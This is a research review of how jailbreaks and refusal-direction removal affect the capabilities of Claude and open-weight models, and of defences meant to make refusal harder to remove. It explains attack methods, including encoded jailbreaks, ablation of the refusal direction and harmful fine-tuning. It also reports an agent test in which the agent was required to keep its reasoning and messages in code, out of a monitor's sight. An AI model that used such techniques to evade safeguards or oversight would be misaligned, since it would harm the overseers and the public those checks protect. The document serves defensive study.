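*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed systems, such as outside testers in the company's bug bounty programme. Nineteen hide the request in some kind of code, and the others use methods such as role-play, planted instructions or added strings of text.

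All five tests were multiple-choice: WMDP, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and tests of laboratory protocols, planning DNA cloning experiments (CloningScenarios) and practical virology. For every combination of model, test and jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They chose the baseline score, without a jailbreak, in the same way.

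The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column is the mean relative loss over all five tests. Zhu and colleagues state this loss for the first and last rows, and the other values in the column follow from their published accuracies.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP biology | CloningScenarios | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
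| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 7.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. The latter, the strongest model, lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study.

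Even the 7.7% depends heavily on one test. The relative loss was about 25% on CloningScenarios and averaged 3.5% on the other four tests. CloningScenarios also seems to have only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points, because its baseline scores are all multiples of 1/33. With maximum thinking, the jailbroken model answered more of these questions correctly on average, but its relative loss increased because the baseline rose much more, from 25 correct answers to 32.

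For misuse, the accuracy a model keeps under a jailbreak matters more than the share it loses. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The next, stronger model may therefore more than make up for the accuracy lost to a jailbreak, so developers can't count on that loss to limit misuse. Opus 4.6 is no longer new, and Franco's tests of jailbreak resistance covered later Anthropic models.

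### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

Much of the loss in weaker models came from failing to read the request. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond and found that accuracy correlated closely with whether the model had decoded the question (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks that don't encode the request, most of the loss disappeared between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and after that it was generally less than 10%.

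This probably explains why larger Llama models had shown no such improvement. The attacks that reduced ability most in the 2025 study had another model rewrite the request, and a more capable target can't recover a number that the rewriting removed. In the 2026 study, each jailbreak was a fixed template, sometimes with the question encoded, so a model that could decode the question still had all the information. If this explanation is right, more capable models lose less ability when a jailbreak makes the question hard to read, but not when it removes information. Neither study tested both kinds of attack on the same set of weak and strong models, which would settle the matter.

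The models available to the earlier researchers also spanned a narrower range of ability. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.8% on WMDP, and the 8B model from the same generation scored 69.5%.

### Knowledge and reasoning

The two studies' figures are hard to reconcile with a general claim that jailbreaks leave a model's reasoning intact. The relative loss, averaged across all the Claude models, was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. WMDP questions mostly test recall, while many GPQA Diamond questions require several steps of reasoning.

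Zhu and colleagues measured how much each test depends on reasoning by subtracting the score when a model had to answer at once from its best score with reasoning, both without a jailbreak. The difference was 1 percentage point on WMDP, about 7 on the protocol and virology tests, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models generally lost more on tests with a larger difference (a rank correlation of 0.90). There was no clear relationship for Haiku 4.5, which lost 30% to 40% on every test, presumably because it often failed before it had a question to reason about.

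A correlation over five tests is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, since the tests also differ in subject and length. The published results don't fit the pattern exactly, because the average loss in accuracy was slightly higher on CloningScenarios than on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning by this measure.

The 2025 result on harder maths doesn't contradict this pattern. School and competition problems both need reasoning, so comparing them tests the effect of difficulty rather than the difference between recall and reasoning.

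Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may lose ability because the jailbreak and the problem use the same limited capacity, and a small early mistake then ruins every later step. They didn't test this, but they did find that jailbreaks that add more text to a prompt tend to reduce ability more (a rank correlation of 0.69), and that this holds both for codes and for other methods. They also cite a study in which models could translate a code accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it, so reading a coded question and reasoning in code may be separate difficulties.

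Extra thinking removed much of the loss on GPQA Diamond. Opus 4.6 lost 17.5% of its accuracy without extra thinking and 5.5% with maximum thinking. "Reasoning largely intact" is therefore a fair description of how a strong model with time to think answers exam questions under most of these jailbreaks. The description doesn't fit Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%.

Shahani and colleagues used a similar phrase for chains of thought under activation noise, but in their experiments nothing in the prompt needed decoding.

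### What an average loss leaves out

The two studies treat unanswered questions differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak, it refuses 50 and gets 40 of the other 50 right. The 2025 method excludes the refusals, so jailbroken accuracy is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the tax is zero. The 2026 method includes all 100 questions, so accuracy falls to 40%, a loss of half the original 80%.

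Scoring only the questions a model answers measures how good its answers are, but this can be misleading if a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions. Scoring every question, including those it refuses, measures how much an attacker gets from one pass through the list.

The questions in the Claude study are harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse them. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss for every jailbreak, whether or not it could get a harmful request answered, and most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The mean loss therefore includes many jailbreaks that nobody would use against the deployed product. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, and would choose one that reduces the model's ability only slightly.

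Harmless questions also can't show whether a model withholds information when it answers a harmful one. It might leave out a step or give a vaguer answer, and a multiple-choice biology test wouldn't detect this. The researchers assume that the losses they measured carry over to harmful requests. They also expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but they tested only one family of models on one subject.

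### Longer tasks

Most of these tests measure single answers, but a person who wants help with a real project might have an agent search, plan and write over many steps. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of such an agent, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The agent used tools to work through 30 open-ended biology tasks and could hand parts of the work to other agents.

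Without a jailbreak it scored 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks it lost an average of 40% of that score, leaving about 35%. The ordinary Opus 4.6 lost about 11% on the multiple-choice tests. The agentic losses ranged from under 2% for the mildest jailbreak to 76% for the worst.

Part of the loss of ability came from staying hidden. With the original coded jailbreaks, the agent decoded the task once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor could read. The researchers then required the agent to keep its reasoning and its messages to other agents in code. It did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the code.

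This makes the 40% hard to interpret. An agent that stayed in code throughout might have done worse, while a more skilful attacker might find a disguise that reduces ability less. The test also had only thirty tasks. The result does suggest that a small loss on exam questions may not stay small over a long project, which would fit the idea that mistakes build up from step to step. But Nikolić and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents that found little loss of ability, though it tried only one jailbreak.

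### Removing the refusal direction

Someone who can edit a model's weights doesn't need to disguise a request, so the model doesn't have to decode it. Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 of their chat models before and after ablating the refusal direction. On average, scores fell by about 0.5 percentage points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 0.8 on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Average scores on three tests of science questions and everyday common sense also changed very little. Most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

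Qwen 7B was an exception, falling from 48.1% to 41.8% on school maths, a relative loss of 13%, and by two points on MMLU. Yi 34B also had small but statistically significant losses on two tests. Size alone doesn't explain these losses, since several smaller models lost almost nothing.

Ablation seems to do less damage than subtracting the whole refusal vector, which also stops refusals. Arditi and colleagues measured how well each altered model predicted the original model's answers to harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the prediction error was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

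The earlier two-number example shows why. Ablation removes the average harmless request's whole component along the refusal direction, which moves the request by 2.2. Subtraction moves it by 5, the length of r, to a place where ordinary requests don't usually fall.

These tests left out the chat format, following a public leaderboard's practice, so they measured the models in a slightly different setting from the one people use. The researchers used several measures of general quality because they consider each one flawed.

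### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, was the only test on which every ablated model did worse. Scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points, with an average of 3.2. The ablated Llama model that Kabir and Tiganj tested had a similar drop.

A model can score lower here without having forgotten facts, because many of the questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where declining to go along with the question is part of a good answer. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model answered that the government doesn't lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The ablated version answered that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

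Both versions could recognize that the evidence was lacking, but only the original rejected the premise. Refusing a harmful request and correcting a loaded question may depend partly on the same direction. If so, ablation makes the model more likely to agree with users as well as to comply with harmful requests, and anyone using the edited model for ordinary research would get slightly worse answers on disputed subjects.

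Ablation can also shift judgement on tasks that the original model never refused. Young cites a study in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on such a task. Ordinary knowledge tests would be unlikely to detect this shift.

### Damage that the first token doesn't reveal

Young tested ability in newer and mostly larger models, on five tests of harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), school maths, following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Across 42 edited models, the mean change over the five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The gains are probably noise, because a gain of 2.4 points on HumanEval is only four of its 164 problems.

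A mean can hide a larger loss on one kind of task. One edited version of OLMo-2-32B, for example, lost 13.2 points on MBPP.

People who remove refusal from a model usually want to keep the rest of it intact, so their software looks for edits that barely change its behaviour on harmless requests. A quick check is to compare the original and edited models' probabilities for the first token of each answer. All 42 edits stayed within a limit on this change. But across 56 edited models, the size of the first-token change was almost unrelated to the change in ability (a rank correlation of −0.03).

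Comparing whole answers worked better. Young took the original model's answers to 350 harmless requests and measured how much less likely the edited model found them:

divergence = average over all tokens of (log p_original − log p_edited)

If the original model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the edited model gives it 0.6, the difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. That is slightly above the largest average difference for any of the 42 models. The average difference had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability, so models that diverged more tended to lose more ability, though with many exceptions.

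A test of a single token is a poor measure of ability because the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the output. Suppose an edit has a 0.5% chance of introducing a fatal mistake at each token. The first token would be fine 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token program would avoid every such mistake only about 37% of the time (0.995^200). Answers to school maths and factual questions may be less affected, because the model can reword a sentence without changing the answer.

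The two largest losses happened within the first-token limit, in two models outside the main 42. Young had adjusted one ablation method to suit the way Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output. In Gemma-4-31B, the adjusted edit lowered scores by 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP and about 10 each on instructions and general knowledge. The mean loss was 21.4 points, which implies that the school maths score hardly changed and that testing only maths would have missed the damage. In OLMo-2-32B, the adjusted edit lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, again mostly in programming.

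Formatting could explain part of the Gemma loss. A programming test runs the code the model writes, so a correct program can fail if it is in the wrong format.

The adjusted edit removed more refusals from Gemma-4-31B than the standard version did, but other results in the same study suggest that thorough removal doesn't require a large loss of ability. A different method left Gemma-4-31B refusing 0.6% of 972 harmful requests, with a mean loss of no more than 4.2 points. A publicly available edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, and its average ability was within a point of the original's.

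Young edited each of the larger models only once per method, and ran all these tests with the models' separate reasoning mode switched off. The tests therefore provide little evidence about long chains of thought or agentic work, where the Claude results suggest damage would be easiest to find.

A model that keeps its ability also isn't necessarily competent at harmful tasks. The HarmBench judge classified about a quarter of the larger edited models' non-refusals as not harmful. Young cites a study in which removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, edited coding models complied with requests to plant security flaws in software, but their success rate depended on model size.

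## Defences that make refusal harder to remove

Strong models keep most of their ability when they stop refusing, so developers can't rely on worse answers to limit the harm. They have tried to make refusal harder to remove, to reduce the dangerous knowledge an attacker could recover, and to add checks outside the model. Most of the training methods need only the finished weights and some further fine-tuning, so a company that adapts someone else's open model can use them too. These methods don't protect copies that people downloaded before the training was applied.

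### Practising refusal without the refusal direction

If refusal depends mostly on one direction, a model can practise refusing without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests in their training data, and trained the model to refuse them anyway. In simplified form, their method, ReFAT, minimises

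loss = −[p × log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) + (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful request) + log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

Here p is the chance of removing the direction from a harmful request. The direction moves as the weights change, so the researchers recalculated it every few steps.

With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time before this training and 10.4% after it, averaged over three judge models. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left Llama's rate at 50.8%, so the larger drop came from practising refusal without the direction. That practice lowered Llama's MMLU score by 0.7 points and did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

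ReFAT also helped against adversarial prompts. Yu and colleagues had found that four kinds of prompt attack moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction in all three models. Restoring the usual component along that direction made the attacks fail. This extends what Arditi and colleagues saw with a single suffix on one small model. After ReFAT, optimised suffixes worked on Llama 13.3% of the time, down from 27.1%. Some of the suffixes that still worked led the model to use Italian or slang. The researchers calculated the direction from ordinary English requests, so the training probably covered too narrow a range of language.

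In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied the same idea to permanent edits. At each training step, they made a copy of the model, edited it at the layer where the edit did the most damage, and adjusted the original's weights to make the copy less likely to give harmful answers. In Gemma 3 1B, this cut the success rate of such edits from 93% to 49%, but the model went from refusing no harmless instructions to refusing 11% of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but the training gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning.

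### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and alike, which may be why one direction captures them so well. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models on more detailed refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and explain why. In the bakery example, the model would describe sourdough, decline to give the secret recipe, and add that the recipe belongs to the bakery. The training data paired 4,289 harmful requests with these refusals and also included 5,711 ordinary instructions.

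| Model | Refusal before removal | After removal | With longer refusals, before | With longer refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The drop shrank from about 80 points to less than 10. The training lowered each model's MMLU score by about one point. Removing the direction afterwards did more damage than it does to an ordinary model. Llama and the smaller Qwen each lost about five points, and some of Llama's replies became incoherent. This damage makes the attack less useful and suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from other abilities.

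Abu Shairah and colleagues think that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions. Another study, cited by Young, lends this some support. It found that more varied refusal openings made single-direction removal less effective in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. A simpler possibility is that the attack measured its direction too early for models trained on longer refusals. It took the measurement in the prompt, just before the reply. An ordinary model's refusal begins with an apology, but these models begin with a neutral overview, so the activations at that point may have little to do with declining. An attacker could measure after the overview instead, which Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test.

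### Removing the signal an attacker measures

An attacker usually finds the refusal direction by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models to make that comparison uninformative. Their measure of how well the two groups separate along the direction is

separation = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

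In the earlier two-number example, the averages along the refusal direction were 7.2 and 2.2. If each group has a variance of 2, the separation is 25/4 = 6.25. If training moves the averages to 4.8 and 4.6, the separation falls to 0.04/4 = 0.01, and a direction calculated from those averages carries almost no information about harm. Because the measure divides by the variances, training can't reduce the separation just by shrinking all the activations.

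Erasing the difference entirely could erase refusal too, so Brugere and colleagues also trained each model to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. The model then has to refuse by some means that this kind of removal doesn't affect.

Abu Shairah and colleagues found that their models kept harmful and harmless requests further apart after an attack, and they attribute the models' robustness to that distance. This seems to contradict the explanation for longer refusals, but the two can both hold. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the groups in the final activations, while the other explanation concerns overlap along a single direction. Two groups can be far apart overall and still overlap along the direction an attacker targets.

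Other defences use a decoy. Young cites one that adds a strong false signal, so that the attacker removes that signal and leaves refusal in place. It cut the success rate of an automated editing attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. The decoy might not work against an attack that doesn't estimate a direction.

### Training with disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training looks for the disturbance that weakens refusal most, then trains the model to withstand it. It chooses weights θ to minimise

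the largest value, over all disturbances δ no longer than ε, of loss(refusal | activations + δ)

In the earlier safety-margin example, a disturbance that lowered the request's score from 16 to 8 would put it below the refusal threshold of 10. Training can prevent this by raising the initial score or by making the score less sensitive to the disturbance.

Yu and colleagues tested a released Llama-3-8B that had been trained this way. Optimised suffixes worked 9.1% of the time, less often than against ReFAT, but removing the refusal direction still worked 45.0% of the time. Removing the direction may move the activations further than the training allowed for. Searching for the worst disturbance also takes more compute. By their count, it needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model, compared with 1.5 and 1 for ReFAT.

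*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses random noise, which takes less compute. The researchers first identified each model's fragile layers, where adding random noise turned safe replies into harmful ones. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, adds noise at those layers and trains the model to give its original safe reply. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's general ability.

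| Model | Attack success at the most fragile layer | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% |

These three are the chat models among the six they trained. The benefit ranged from large to slight, and the test used the same kind of noise as the training. The paper also reports that accuracy on a test of everyday common sense stayed within five points of the original, but the researchers chose the blend of weights to keep it in that range.

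Gu and colleagues describe the disturbances as small, which is hard to accept. They rescaled each random vector to match the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, which gives the two vectors exactly the same length. In a model that rescales its activations, as Llama does, adding such a vector at nearly a right angle shrinks every part of the original to about 71% of its former strength. A model that withstands this is fairly robust, but a failure doesn't show that a small disturbance would be enough to break it.

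Circuit-breaker training pushes the activations that go with harmful *answers* away from their normal values, so that the model can't continue harmful text even if a jailbreak gets it started. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar aim in *Align in Depth*. They found that alignment was shallow in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Once a harmful answer was two tokens long, the chat version was about as likely to continue it as the pretrained version, which had no safety tuning.

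Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to recognise harm as it writes its answer, and to move towards a harmless answer on the same subject. They got these harmless answers by having a model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one and reply to that. A request for the bakery's recipe might become a question about how bakers develop recipes. They report that six kinds of attack on two models had low or near-zero success, and that the models mistakenly refused fewer requests. They expect the model to depend less on one refusal direction because it no longer relies on one stock response.

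### Seven defences under the same attacks

Researchers usually test a defence against the attack they built it for. Brugere and colleagues retrained seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran five attacks on each. Four attacks edited the weights, and the fifth forced the reply to begin with compliant words. They combined the results in one score:

composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

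All the parts run from 0 to 1. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average harm score after two of the attacks, its composite score, and the average composite score for all the models tested. Booster is designed to defend against harmful fine-tuning, and AMRA disguises refusal activations under random aliases.

| Defence | Harm, direction removed | Harm, automated search for edits | Composite, Qwen2.5-7B | Composite, average |
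|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Training on simulated edits | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

ReFAT did well in the original study, but here it scored lower than no defence on five of the eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B it barely helped against the attack it trains for, and it made the model much easier to break with a forced opening (0.53 versus 0.10). Yu and colleagues hadn't tested a Qwen model, and the attackers here could choose the layer that worked best.

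A harm score alone is not enough to judge a defence. With AMRA, this model had its lowest harm score, but only about half of its replies were coherent. Latent adversarial training had a similar problem on Llama 3.2 1B, where harm fell to 0.003 because the model refused 86% of harmless requests.

The ranking of defences depends partly on their settings. Brugere and colleagues ran every defence at its published defaults, and at those settings circuit breakers did nothing useful for Qwen2.5-7B. After a search across 100 trained versions, the circuit breakers' composite score rose from 0.46 to 0.76. This suggests that circuit breakers can work but need tuning for each model, which makes them harder to apply.

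INSEP's lead over the other defences is large, but its inventors ran the comparison. They trained only INSEP against forced openings, and the attackers mostly used prompts that overlapped with its training data. No attacker recalculated its method specifically to beat the defended model. The study also didn't test fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about whether INSEP's refusals would survive an attacker who tries to remove them through further training.

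### Resisting further training

Tamper-resistant training is meant for exactly that person. At each step, the developer makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it briefly on harmful answers as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then changes the *original* weights so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful:

loss = average over simulated attacks of (harmfulness after the attack) + λ × (damage to ordinary answers)

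The coefficient λ sets how much performance in ordinary use counts during training. The developer hopes to find model weights that a few steps of harmful training can't turn into a model useful to an attacker.

With a second approach, an attacker can still train the model to give harmful answers, but the training also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. The defence arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers points opposite to the gradient for ordinary tasks. For example, if the harmful gradient is (3, 4) and the ordinary one is (−3, −4), their dot product is −25. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step that lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 raises the ordinary loss by the same amount.

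Kuo and colleagues tested both approaches, and three other fine-tuning defences, on Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time on the undefended model, 50.4% after tamper-resistant training and 73.4% with the backfiring defence. They then tried removing the refusal direction, which none of these defences was designed to resist. This succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on the defended models, compared with 99% without a defence. The backfiring defence did worst because only gradient steps trigger it, and removing a direction takes none.

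Those rates are high because the attacker had 96 edited versions of the model, and a request counted as broken if *any* of them answered it harmfully. Anyone who can run an open model can try that many versions, but they then have to pick out the good answer from up to 96, which is hard if they don't already know it. When the attacker chose a single edit in advance, the success rate against the backfiring defence was still 58% on one set of requests. Against tamper-resistant training the rate was 6%, hardly more than with no attack.

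The paper's results on tamper-resistant training are inconsistent. On the same model and set of requests, direct edits succeeded 83% of the time in one experiment and 26% in another, probably because the researchers had trained the defended models differently. For a second set of requests, one table lists 33% and another lists 77% for what should be the same test.

Tamper-resistant training lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, which removed nearly half of its margin over random guessing. The model also answered 29% of HarmBench's harmful requests without any attack, up from 7%.

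Simulated attacks are also limited in length. Kuo and colleagues simulated between 4 and 16 steps of harmful training, while a real attacker can continue for thousands. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. Young adds that small changes to an attack can overturn a claim that a defence is durable. Combining defences helped somewhat. Tamper-resistant training together with training on simulated edits held harmful fine-tuning to 43% and direct edits to 67%. This was the best overall result in that comparison, but it would still count as a failure by ordinary standards.

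### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open models will require eliminating harmful knowledge, because knowledge that is only suppressed can be recovered. The most direct approach is never to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filter pretraining data and present this as a safeguard against tampering for open-weight models. If the bakery's recipe was never in the training text, a model whose refusals have been removed will answer the customer but won't be able to give the recipe.

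An attacker needs only a small edit or a few examples to recover knowledge that a model has but refuses to share, as the earlier experiments showed. If the knowledge was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to find the material and then train the model on it or put it in the prompt. Someone who already has the right documents can do either, and an agent with a search tool might find them by itself. So filtering helps most against people who lack the material and wouldn't know where to look.

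Only the developer who pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data, and only before training starts. The developer also has to decide what to exclude in subjects such as microbiology, where the same paper can help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and a strict filter will make the model worse at legitimate science. Filtering also doesn't help with threats, scams or hateful messages, which need no special knowledge.

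Young cites another defence that leaves hazardous knowledge in the model and accepts the loss of refusal, but makes the edited model answer most hazardous requests with convincing falsehoods. An attacker who can check the answers will notice that they are false, but an honest user who triggers them by mistake may not.

### Whether newer open models resist better

If developers were building such defences into their models, refusals should be harder to remove from newer releases. The developer of one removal method reported that direction-based removal worked easily on older models, while recent ones often resisted it. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Each model got the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could change its behaviour on harmless requests. A judge model then counted how many of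 972 harmful requests each model refused.

Newer models kept more refusal than older ones in some pairs and less in others. After direction-based removal, the difference (newer minus older) ranged from −1 to +37 percentage points. After removal with a method that optimises the weights without estimating a direction, it ranged from −26 to +34. Across the four larger pairs, the average difference after direction-based removal was about +13 points, with a 95% interval from −14 to +39, so the data can't establish whether newer models generally keep more or less refusal.

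These results depend a good deal on chance in the search. When Young repeated the search for the smallest pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9 points and by up to 25, and an apparent 14-point gap between the newer and older model disappeared. The larger pairs had only one run per method. After allowing for this variation, Young found a clear increase only in the OLMo pair under both of the statistical models tried.

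The results also depend on the starting point and the choice of requests. In three of the pairs, the newer model already refused 13 to 18 points more often before any edit. In the Gemma pair, the increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the four public test sets.

Young's figures measure how much refusal remains after one fixed effort to remove it, so a model's true resistance to a more determined attempt may be lower. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than the best version from the study's own search.

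### Filters and access controls

A company that hosts a model can add defences outside the model's weights. It can run one classifier on requests and another on answers, limit how often an account can send requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. If refusal fails for 10% of attacks, a filter misses 20%, and the two fail independently, 2% of attacks succeed. In practice the rate is probably higher, because attackers will look for wordings that get past both, but each extra layer still makes their job harder. Filters also use computing time and block some legitimate requests, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own classifiers.

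The filter is a separate program, so anyone who runs open weights on their own machine can leave it out. Without it, the 2% in the example goes back to 10%, and fine-tuning or an edit can raise it much further. Rate limits and account bans no longer apply either. Brugere and colleagues describe the attacker as having white-box access and effectively unlimited computing time. A company that builds a product on an open model can still use filters to protect itself from its own customers, but those filters don't affect other copies of the model.

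Legal terms are weaker still, because a licence "is not a technical control", as Young writes. Young withheld five edited Gemma models because Google's policy forbids attempts to get round their safety filters. The edited versions of one OLMo model are behind a gate that records who downloads them but approves everyone automatically. For the other nine models in the study, other people had already published versions with refusals removed.

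The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that open-weight models are harder to safeguard, and that robustness varies with the effort a developer puts into defences. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how to estimate the worst-case risks of open-weight models, and Kuo and colleagues cite them for the assumption that an adversary can fine-tune such a model for any harmful task. That assumption is a sensible basis for deciding on a release. A low attack success rate in the original model is weak evidence of how modified copies will behave, so it is more useful to test what the model can do without its refusals.

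For that test, Young recommends at least two different kinds of removal method, repeated searches with different seeds, harmful requests from more than one source and at least two judges, with people checking a sample of the cases where the judges disagree. Testing one pair of models isn't enough to judge whether newer models resist direction-based removal, because the newer model did in the OLMo pair but not in the Mistral pair. The protocol doesn't cover fine-tuning, which a developer would have to test separately before publishing a model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.
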